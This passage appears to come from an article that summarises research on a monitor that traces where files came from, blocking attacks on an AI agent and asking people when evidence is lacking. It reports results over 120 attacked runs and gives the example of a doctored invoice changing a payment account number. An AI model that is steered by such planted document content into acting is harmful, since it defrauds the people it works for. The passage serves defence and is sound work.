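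Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software block what it can recognise and asking people only when it lacks the evidence to decide. In their tests with one model, a monitor that traced where files came from reduced harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. If the software stopped the doctored payment and asked the employee, the request should show that the account number came from the supplier's invoice and differs from the one on file.
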